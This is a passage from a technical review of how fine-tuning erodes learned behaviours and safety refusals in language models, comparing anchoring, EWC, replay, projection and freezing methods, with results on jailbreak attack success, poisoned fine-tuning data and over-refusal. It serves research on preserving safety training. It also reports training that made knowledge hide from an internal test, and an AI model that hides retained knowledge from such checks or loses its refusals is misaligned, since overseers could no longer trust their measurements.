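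Detecting rare failures requires many trials. If a model passes 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit is about 0.1 per cent. Even common behaviours are hard to measure precisely with 100 prompts. One of Glass and colleagues' models refused 63 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, with a confidence interval from 53 to 72 per cent.

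The rate of a lost behaviour can also rise without the model recovering it. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it generate the second half. It nearly always continued with the remaining rules, so examples of the lost behaviour did not bring it back. Much later in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common again at the top level, where one rule joins the two halves, because the model could no longer identify what the first half stood for. Many of its second halves did not fit the first under any rule, and some matched a deleted rule by chance. The researchers could distinguish this from a recovery because they had also counted invalid sequences.

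Some methods look for changes that nobody listed in advance. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, then ranks the tokens by how much fine-tuning affected them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent with access to this comparison was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces, so their absence does not prove that nothing changed.

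### Internal representations

To test whether the model could still read the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues replaced one rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations for the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the model represents both the same way. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps than the model took to stop writing with deleted rules. It then fell at about the same time for all the levels tested, although the model had stopped writing with deleted rules at one level after another.

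They confirmed this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a symbol from the model's activations. They fitted the probe on sequences without deleted rules and tested it on sequences with them, so it could succeed only if the model still represented deleted rules the same way as their synonyms.

A model can score well on such a test even if it no longer shows the behaviour. For a long time, this model represented the deleted rules almost perfectly but rarely used them.

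Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested how well internal signals predict the return of lost knowledge. They examined 398 models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. In 85 per cent of them, the facts were more accessible internally than in a model that had never learned them. This accessibility predicted how fast a model would recover the facts under further training, but not which facts would return. When Song and colleagues trained models directly to lower the measured accessibility, it fell, but more of the knowledge came back later, which suggests that the training had made the knowledge harder for the test to detect without removing it. Developers should therefore keep at least one internal test out of the training loss.

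### Relearning a lost behaviour

Two models can behave alike and still differ in how quickly they relearn. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained to suppress an ability regained it quickly with further training. New models trained to imitate them suppressed the ability equally well but regained it much more slowly.

Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and retrained each on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 per cent of the rules used at a given level. Checkpoints with intact representations relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations were gone, checkpoints kept this advantage only at the top level.

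Relearning began to slow while the linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, so retraining had more to undo. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the representations are gone. These results come from a single run without an anchor.

The comparison also needs a control, because a model may relearn a fact quickly only because it has seen the same names and sentence patterns before. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, such as the name of an element in an imaginary world (zoridium). Control models were trained on the same names and answers without the fact that linked them. After further training on other material, models that had once learned the fact relearned it faster than the controls. Models that had learned a wrong answer to the same question had no such advantage. Relearning saved about 18 per cent of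 the training needed to teach a new fact, or less than one step out of about four.

### Steady change or accumulated noise

The two stages of forgetting suggest two causes, which Luo and colleagues separated by changing the learning rate. Under Adam, as calculated earlier, a weight moves about αt in t steps if they all point the same way, and about α√t if their directions are random. The time needed to cover a distance D is therefore

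- D/α for a steady gradient
- (D/α)² for accumulated noise

If the learning rate is ten times as high, a change driven by a steady gradient should happen in a tenth of the time, and a change driven by noise in a hundredth of the time.

They fine-tuned the model at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against time multiplied by the learning rate, so the data steadily pushed the model to stop writing with those rules. The curves for the representations coincided when plotted against time multiplied by the square of the learning rate. In the later stage, displacement also grew with the square root of time, as in a random walk, so noise slowly eroded the model's ability to read the deleted rules.

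A second experiment ruled out another explanation, that the continuing pressure against deleted rules was also destroying their representations. Luo and colleagues removed a token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest, a gap that makes it about 3,000 times less probable than the top token. With this change, the use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of falling further, but the representations decayed exactly as before.

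Slow forgetting can have causes other than noise. *A Deafening Silence* attributes the forgetting it studied to a steady downward push on the scores of absent tokens, which Adam enlarges into full-sized steps. The paper's remedy is to shorten those steps by raising ε, the constant in Adam's divisor, for the output layer only. This removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in all seven configurations where training was stable, in models with up to 12 billion weights. The learning-rate test could help a developer tell such a steady push from noise before choosing an anchor.

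### What the anchor preserved

In their anchoring experiment, Luo and colleagues added a decoupled pull toward the pretrained weights, θ0. The pull acted on the weight matrices and token embeddings, but not on the scaling factors in the normalization layers. They tried several values of λ and compared the results with ordinary decoupled weight decay. They ran each setting four times, with different grammars and starting weights.

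| Setting | Writing with deleted rules | Displacement | Reading deleted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | Falls quickly to near zero | Keeps growing | Lost much later |
| Weakest pull toward θ0 | Falls equally quickly | Stops growing | Lost, but later than without a pull |
| Strong pull toward θ0 | Falls equally quickly, to a slightly higher final rate | Stops growing at a smaller value | Kept for the whole run |
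| Strong weight decay | Falls equally quickly | Grows as the weights shrink toward zero | Lost earlier than without decay |

The pull takes effect over about 1/(αλ) steps. The model stopped using the deleted rules long before that, so the pull did not slow the initial change. It did not bring the behaviour back later either, even at the greatest strength. Suppressing the deleted rules required only a small displacement of the weights, and the fine-tuning gradient maintained it against the pull. A much stronger pull would presumably have kept the behaviour, but only by preventing the model from learning the reduced grammar.

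Weight decay had the opposite effect on the representations because it moves the weights away from their pretrained values. When 1/(αλ) was shorter than the time noise needed to erode the representations, they disappeared after about 1/(αλ) steps. When it was longer, noise caused most of the erosion first, and weight decay made the representations disappear only slightly sooner.

This is the closest available test of the comparison with leakage. The update has the form of a leakage term, and the learning-rate test indicates that the late movement is the kind of drift leakage is meant to stop. Training also lasted long enough for the pull to have an effect, unlike in many fine-tuning runs. The comparison with weight decay matches the choice in adaptive control between leakage toward good nominal values and leakage toward zero.

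The result agrees with control theory and with the earlier noise calculation. The pull stopped drift from accumulating but did not remove the changes that the data consistently produced. As with directional leakage, this effect suits an estimator better than a model whose old behaviour is worth keeping.

The deleted rules were an especially hard case for the anchor because they competed with the remaining rules for the same positions, so every training example made them less probable. The insurer's claims letters do not compete with refusals so directly. If training on the letters affects refusals mainly through noise, an anchor might protect refusals better than it protected the deleted rules, but only tests of refusal can show whether it does.

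### Two languages and larger models

Luo and colleagues repeated the main experiment on natural language, without the anchor. They trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. When they then fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before the hundredth step.

To test whether the model could still represent French, the researchers compared its activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. If the two become more alike, the model is losing the ability to represent a coherent sentence. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps. When the researchers trained the model on both languages again, checkpoints from before this point recovered French almost immediately, while those from 1,000 steps onward took nearly as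 long as a model that had only ever learned English. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which differs much more from English.

The gap between the two stages was much shorter than in the grammar experiment. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in some cases when Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights were fine-tuned to use one style of indentation or text formatting in code. They did not test the anchor on any of these models, so the evidence that it preserves representations comes entirely from the 12.6-million-weight transformer.

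The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model lost some of its ability to predict at first, then slowly learned the new grammar. They did not study anchoring in that setting or in reinforcement learning.

The length of training also matters. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their chat models for 1,024 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, a pull with λ = 0.01 would need about ten million steps to take effect. The refusals returned within the 1,024 steps, in which such a pull would hardly affect drift.

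## Keeping safety training intact during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing this damage, notes that the effect occurs across families of openly released models.

The damage can build up over several updates. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then computer code, using low-rank adaptation with no protection for its safety training. The model's safety score, an average of measures of refusal, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. After further fine-tuning on finance and science, it was 24.9.

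Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse more often. In an experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 per cent. Because the effect varies, developers have to measure it for their own model and data.

### Penalties, replay and merging

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting and test whether methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals. They gave the pretrained model LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or on writing Python code.

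They compared two penalties, three forms of replay and one form of model merging. One penalty was EWC, with the safety-trained weights as the reference. The other, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalizes changes in the model's last hidden layer on the new task's examples.

Replay methods keep some safety examples, here amounting to 5 per cent of the task data, and use them during fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay (DER) trains the model to reproduce the scores the safety-trained model gave to possible tokens on these examples. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on these examples. Refresh Learning mixes the examples into the training data and adds a short unlearning step before each update.

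The merging method, MagMax, compares the safety-trained model with the fine-tuned one. For each weight, it takes whichever model's change from the pretrained value is larger in magnitude.

The table shows the results on harmless data. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answered, so lower is better. Accuracy on the new task is also a percentage.

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: accuracy | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
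|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

Replay methods preserved safety training best. Averaged over the three tasks, the attack success rate was 39.5 per cent without protection, 18.4 with EWC, 9.2 with merging, 3.0 with LwF and below 1 with each replay method. Accuracy with A-GEM, one of the replay methods, also stayed within 2.2 points of the unprotected model's on every task.

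EWC was too weak on mathematics, where the model learned almost as much as it did without protection but still answered 45 per cent of the harmful requests. It was too strong on code, where the model's accuracy was less than half that of the unprotected model, though it still answered almost 9 per cent of the harmful requests. A weaker penalty might have restored its coding ability, but the model would probably have refused fewer harmful requests.

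Replay has an advantage here because it uses safety examples throughout fine-tuning, while EWC uses them only beforehand. But replay did not need many examples. In a later test of DER, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

### Harmful examples in the data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can't be sure that every customer's data are harmless. Alssum and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with harmful examples making up 10 per cent of the data. Without protection, attack success rose to between 77 and 87 per cent, depending on the task. It was between 1.7 and 5.9 per cent with DER and between 6.8 and 16.6 per cent with A-GEM.

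The test did not include EWC, but it did include Lisa, which alternates between replaying safety examples and training on the new task, and anchors the weights by penalizing movement away from their recent values. Attacks on models trained with Lisa succeeded between 1.2 and 6.6 per cent of the time, so a weight penalty can be part of an effective defence. The experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed.

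LwF's attack success rates were identical, to one decimal place, for harmless and poisoned data on all three tasks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be wrong. On mathematics with 30 per cent harmful examples, LwF failed, with an attack success rate of 59.9 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for Lisa and 4.8 per cent for DER.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many requests. With 10 per cent harmful data, models trained with DER refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and those trained with Lisa refused 9 to 24 per cent. The unprotected model refused about 1 per cent.

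DER also worked on other models. On the mathematics task it reduced attack success from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent for Gemma-2B. Mistral's accuracy fell by 1.6 points and Gemma's rose by 2.2.

### EWC in other safety tests

Two 2026 studies also found that EWC gave limited protection. When Guo and colleagues added it to their sequence of medical, legal and coding tasks, Llama's final safety score rose from 43.6 to 52.1 and Mistral's from 39.2 to 48.8, recovering just under a fifth of the points each model had lost. Mixing 10 per cent safety examples into each task's data worked better, giving final scores of 64.8 and 61.2.

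In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless data sets, one after another. EWC reduced the average attack success rate from 36.7 to 17.4 per cent for Qwen2.5, but only from 16.6 to 14.1 per cent for Qwen3 and from 44.2 to 40.2 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. On a broader set of attacks, those against LLaMA-3.1 succeeded slightly more often with EWC (31.0 per cent) than without it (27.8 per cent), though the difference was within the variation between runs.

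EWC's low Fisher values for confident models and its neglect of interactions between weights may explain these results, but neither study tested this.

### A robot trained in two stages

EWC was more successful in a robot-navigation model. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with OmniVLA, a seven-billion-weight model that turns camera images and goals into movements. OmniVLA steered around people and objects in much the same way, so in the first training stage the researchers taught it to give people more room. They made matched examples by replacing pedestrians in recorded images with objects such as traffic cones.

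The second stage trained the model to slow down or stop before a collision. The researchers looked about one second ahead in each recording and marked moments when the robot would come too close to an obstacle. This training could have overwritten what the model learned in the first stage, so they used EWC to pull the trainable weights toward their values at the end of that stage. They estimated the Fisher information on frames in which no danger was approaching.

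The table shows how protection affected the final model. Near-collisions are out of 4,902 test frames. The last column is the percentage of matched scenes in which the model left more room for the person than for the object.

| Protection during the second stage | Near-collisions | More room for people (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,593 | 74 |
| EWC on safe frames | 671 | 87 |
| The same, plus frozen middle-layer weights | 374 | 84 |
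| The same, plus EWC on the matched scenes | 334 | 93 |

EWC on safe frames preserved more of the old skill and also improved the new one. A penalty usually slows new learning, but here EWC also reduced side effects of the second stage. Without EWC, 25.2 per cent of frames that were safe under the original model became near-collisions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the full method. The run without EWC had about as many near-collisions in total as the unprotected model in the table, so it probably lacked the frozen weights too. If so, EWC accounts for only part of the difference.

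These figures come mostly from predicted paths in recordings. Wang and colleagues also tested the full method on a four-legged robot, but they compared it only with the original OmniVLA, so those trials do not isolate the effect of EWC. The task also suited EWC, because they had plenty of data for exactly the behaviour they wanted to keep.

### Protecting only some directions

Some methods restrict weight changes only in directions that affect safety, instead of holding all the weights. An early one, SafeLoRA, finds these directions by subtracting the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it then projects a fine-tuning update onto those directions if the update differs too much from them. In Alssum and colleagues' test with 10 per cent harmful data, SafeLoRA still left attack success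 rates of 24 to 72 per cent.

SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' method, looks for the directions in the Fisher information instead:

1. Run the model on 500 safety examples and compute the Fisher matrix for each layer's low-rank weights, including the terms for pairs of weights that EWC omits.
2. Find the few directions that account for 90 per cent of the matrix's total. On average there were about eight per layer.
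3. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the task's gradient that lies along these directions.
4. After each subject, test refusals on 200 other requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent, train briefly on safety examples. Then update the set of protected directions.

If the columns of a matrix V are the protected directions, the third step replaces the gradient g with

g − VVᵀg

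The method restores some of the removed part in layers that matter less for safety. It also adds a KL penalty on safety prompts.

With SafeAnchor, the safety score after the three subjects was 85.2 for Llama and 82.6 for Mistral. The best competing method, which removes conflicting parts of the gradient in a different way, reached 67.4 and 63.8. SafeAnchor's average score on the new subjects was within 1.5 points of unprotected fine-tuning. Most of the safety benefit came from projection. Strict projection alone raised Llama's safety score from 43.6 to 79.6, but it cut the score on the new subjects from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing the projection in the less important layers recovered more than half of that loss.

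The projection does not fully block movement in the protected directions, because Guo and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which has no component along it. If AdamW divides the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.5, the step is proportional to (1, −2), which does have a component along (1, 1). This may be one reason the model still lost some safety. Its safety score fell by about two points with each of the five subjects, to 81.6. If every weekly update did as much damage, little of the original safety training would remain after a year, though most weekly updates would be smaller than learning a new subject.

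### Freezing weights in new coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that freezing selected weights is not enough, because information about safety is spread across many weights and fine-tuning can still overwrite it in those left free. Their method, WSR-Tune, first changes the coordinates that describe the weights, to concentrate this information in fewer numbers. It runs the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and collects the inputs to each weight matrix W. It then finds the main directions in which these inputs vary, which form the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the weights as

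W̃ = WU

Multiplying W̃ by the transpose of U gives W back, so the model's behaviour does not change. Each entry of W̃ measures how one output of the layer responds to one common pattern in the inputs. The method freezes the 10 per cent of entries to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. In leakage terms, σ is infinite for the frozen entries and zero for the others.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and on three kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

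| Method | Average attack success (per cent) | Maths accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Mixing in safety examples (SafeInstr) | 13.6 | 38.4 |
| Penalty based on an alignment direction (AsFT) | 5.3 | 19.7 |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Freezing in the new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.9 | 39.0 |

WSR-Tune balanced safety and accuracy well, but most of the benefit came from freezing. Freezing entries in the original coordinates cut attack success by 11.6 points. Changing the coordinates cut it by another 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The comparison has no run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen, so it can't show whether changing the coordinates affects safety by itself. It might, because AdamW rescales each coordinate separately and so takes different steps when the coordinates change.

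The change of coordinates mattered more in another experiment, on a Llama-2-7B model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. The attack success rate was 53.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 per cent with a tenth of the original weights frozen and 18.4 per cent with half frozen. Freezing a tenth in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7 per cent. The benefit was small for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose rates after ordinary fine-tuning were only 3.6 and 5.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

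### Whether safety has directions of its own

These methods work best if the directions that matter for safety matter little for anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether this holds in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions of the weight change produced by alignment or safety training, then examined how later updates behaved along them.

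Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update depends on these directions no more than a useful one does, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. Compared with keeping an equally large random part of an update, keeping only the part along these directions made a mathematics update more useful and a harmful update more harmful. Any change along these directions seemed to have a large effect.

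They also tried to filter out harm after fine-tuning models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Removing the part of the update along the supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical ability. Removing random parts reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced mathematical ability less. When they compared the main directions of different updates, harmful updates overlapped more with useful updates than with alignment updates.

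Their results count most directly against methods such as SafeLoRA, which take their directions from the difference between two sets of weights. SafeAnchor instead uses the Fisher information on safety examples, and Guo and colleagues point out that a few directions account for most of it. But the 4.4-point loss from strict projection suggests that some of these few directions also matter for other tasks.

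Kim and colleagues reply that the amount of overlap depends on the coordinates. Using examples held out from the choice of frozen directions, they measured how much of the total squared size of a layer's inputs fell on those directions. In the original coordinates, freezing 10 per cent of the entries covered 32 per cent of the total for safety examples and 29 per cent for mathematics. In the new coordinates, the figures were 53 and 36 per cent. The ratio between them rose from 1.12 to 1.48, so the protection became more selective, but the overlap is still large and Kim and colleagues do not claim complete separation. A developer can therefore reduce the conflict between safety and new learning by choosing better directions, but probably cannot eliminate it.

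### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation for why safety training is fragile. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to move them back toward the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to safety training using far less data than pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, because better predictions allow shorter codes. When a small new data set disturbs the model, its fit to each older data set changes in inverse proportion to that set's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes about a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end:

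k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂

The same force stretches both springs, so the stiffer one stretches less. The size of a data set corresponds to the stiffness k, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that data set corresponds to the stretch Δl.

The theorem assumes a model trained on all the data sets together, but real fine-tuning uses only the new one. It also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution. The experiments are therefore important evidence for the theory.

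In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning. They trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training back toward an earlier checkpoint gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

In another experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This fits the theory, but the negative reviews pushed the models in that direction anyway. A model whose outputs differ more from the new data also has larger errors to correct, so it might change faster even without a tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

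Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data moves an aligned model back toward its pretrained version, an effect called elasticity. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 general instructions chosen in different ways. When they used the examples that produced the largest gradients, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence was 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one. With medium-gradient examples, it was 0.18 from the pretrained model and 0.17 from the aligned one. LLaMA-3.1-8B also moved toward its pretrained version when trained on large-gradient examples, but it stayed much closer to the aligned one.

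Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. The gradients of large-gradient examples pointed slightly more in that direction in parts of the last layer, but there was no difference in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary. Many of the large-gradient examples called for short answers where the model would normally write long ones, so the damage may begin with a mismatch in format.

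Despite the comparison with springs, elasticity differs from an anchor penalty. Developers choose to add an anchor penalty, and it pulls on the weights even if the data provide no gradient. Elasticity is a proposed tendency of the model's outputs that appears only when further training disturbs the model. It has no λ to adjust, and it always pulls toward pretraining. Anchoring to the safety-trained checkpoint would oppose this tendency, while anchoring to the pretrained weights would reinforce it.

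Developers can also reduce the disturbance itself. When Bach and colleagues trained only on examples with moderate gradients, the average attack success rate over four tasks fell from 36.7 to 10.2 per cent for Qwen2.5, from 44.2 to 18.3 per cent for LLaMA-3.1 and from 16.6 to 6.0 per cent for Qwen3. This worked better than EWC on all three models and required no safety data, but selecting the examples increased computation by 51 per cent. Limiting the size of the gradients without removing any examples reduced Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2 per cent.

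## Limiting change in outputs and activations directly

A weight penalty needs no inputs, but it constrains the model's behaviour only indirectly. Developers can constrain behaviour more directly by penalising changes in outputs or activations, or by continuing to train on old data, but only for the inputs they sample.

### Three penalties and their costs

An output penalty compares the model's predicted probabilities, q, with those of the reference model, p, on sampled inputs x. The training loss becomes

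L(θ) + λ × average over x of Σ p log(p/q)

The sum over all possible next tokens is the KL divergence. For small weight changes, it amounts to a weight penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix, including the interactions between weights that EWC leaves out.

An activation penalty compares the numbers inside the network. If h(x; θ) stands for the activations at some chosen layers, the loss is

L(θ) + λ × average over x of |h(x; θ) − h(x; θ0)|²

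Replay adds the ordinary training loss on old examples:

L(θ) + λL_old(θ)

| Method | Extra computation | Extra storage | Particular weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Almost none | The reference weights | A small movement can change the outputs a lot |
| KL penalty | A pass through the reference model, and training passes on any old inputs | The reference model and any old inputs | Activations can change while the outputs match |
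| Activation penalty | The same | The same, plus the activations being compared | Later layers can still change the outputs |
| Replay | Training passes on the old examples | The old examples | The examples may differ from what the model already does |

Running the reference model adds about a third to the computation for each input, because computing gradients takes about twice as much work as running the model. Saving the reference predictions in advance avoids this, but with 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, a million positions take 200 gigabytes of storage. Low-rank adaptation removes the need for a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the reference model (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

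How much a KL penalty interferes with new learning depends on where the developer applies it. Suppose the new data give the possible next tokens on some input the probabilities d. If the model can adjust its predictions there freely, the loss and the penalty together are smallest at

q = (d + λp)/(1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of new and old, like the one for leakage, but of outputs instead of weights. With λ = 10, the new data would count for only 9 per cent. On an old input that never occurs in the new data, only the penalty applies, so the best prediction is q = p for any λ. A strong penalty on old inputs therefore need not slow new learning, provided the model can treat old and new inputs differently.

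### Replay without stored data

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the loss on new data alone can be lowest when a model drops an old behaviour entirely. The proof uses a simplified model that produces old outputs with probability β and new ones with probability 1 − β. When the two kinds do not overlap, the loss on new data is −log(1 − β) plus a constant, which is smallest at β = 0. If old examples make up a share r of the data, the minimum moves to β = r. In this model, making new outputs more likely makes old ones less likely. The same is true of the deleted and remaining rules in Luo and colleagues' grammar, but not of refusals and claims letters.

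Developers who lack the old data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small transformer on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. These examples prevented any loss of the earlier skills, which the model otherwise lost completely.

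A larger test used a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on general web text and fine-tuned on mathematics. A KL penalty with λ = 10 gave the least forgetting, whether applied to real pretraining text or to text the model generated. Ordinary replay did almost as well. Low-rank adaptation without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

Replay and the KL penalty have the same average gradient on text that the reference model generated. The penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, while replay uses only the token that the reference model sampled.

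A KL penalty and ordinary replay can have opposite effects when they use text from a source other than the model's pretraining data. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The model's pretraining data are not public, so they used text collected for another model, Olmo 3. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting, but replaying the text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no protection. They suggest that replay made the model learn the unfamiliar text, while the penalty only penalized changes in its predictions.

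They also prompted the Llama model with only the marker that opens a document, and it generated passages resembling pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a piece of Python code. A KL penalty on this text worked equally well. However, such text probably contains few dangerous requests, and the study did not measure refusals. To preserve refusals, a developer would have to supply dangerous requests and let the safety-trained model answer them.

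Replay can't make up for a lack of capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two small models mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The first improved at Spanish without losing English. The second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, apparently because its weights had no room left for new information.

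### Which distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared weight distance and KL divergence as predictors of forgetting. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. The task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so any even digit was a correct answer for a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

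Some runs used supervised fine-tuning with arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit. Others used reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct answer. Each method had about 500 runs across different learning rates and schedules, counting checkpoints saved during training. The researchers then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

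| Measure of change | Inputs used | R² |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the old probabilities | New task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, weighted by the new probabilities | New task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | New task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight change | Old task | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | None | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between output probabilities | New task | 0.56 |
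| Squared activation change | Not stated | 0.55 |
| Absolute activation change | Not stated | 0.52 |
| Absolute weight change | None | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted measure, which EWC penalises, predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence, even though it used inputs from the old task and KL used only inputs from the new one. In some runs the weights moved a long way with no forgetting, and in others forgetting occurred after small movements.

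The comparison pools training methods, and activation change followed a different curve for each one, so it could track forgetting well within one method and still have a low R² overall. Weight distance might likewise be more useful to a developer who always trains the same way. The table also has no figure for ordinary displacement, the distance that a plain anchor penalty limits.

KL divergence also predicted forgetting in a Qwen model with three billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, but the fit was weaker (R² = 0.71). In these experiments, reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

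Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and favours the correct ones. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to two correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. Keeping only its correct answers changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model (weighted by the new probabilities). This is the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always correct. If a teacher instead labels every example with the second answer, training on those labels leads to a divergence of 2.3.

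To test the explanation, they calculated which labels for the digit task required the least KL divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the outputs a model is trained toward matter more than the training method.

### Later tests of the prediction

Later studies give the KL measure mixed support. Its correlation with forgetting was only moderate in *Retaining by Doing* and often negative on one data set in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, yet kept more of its old ability and more of the internal circuit behind it.

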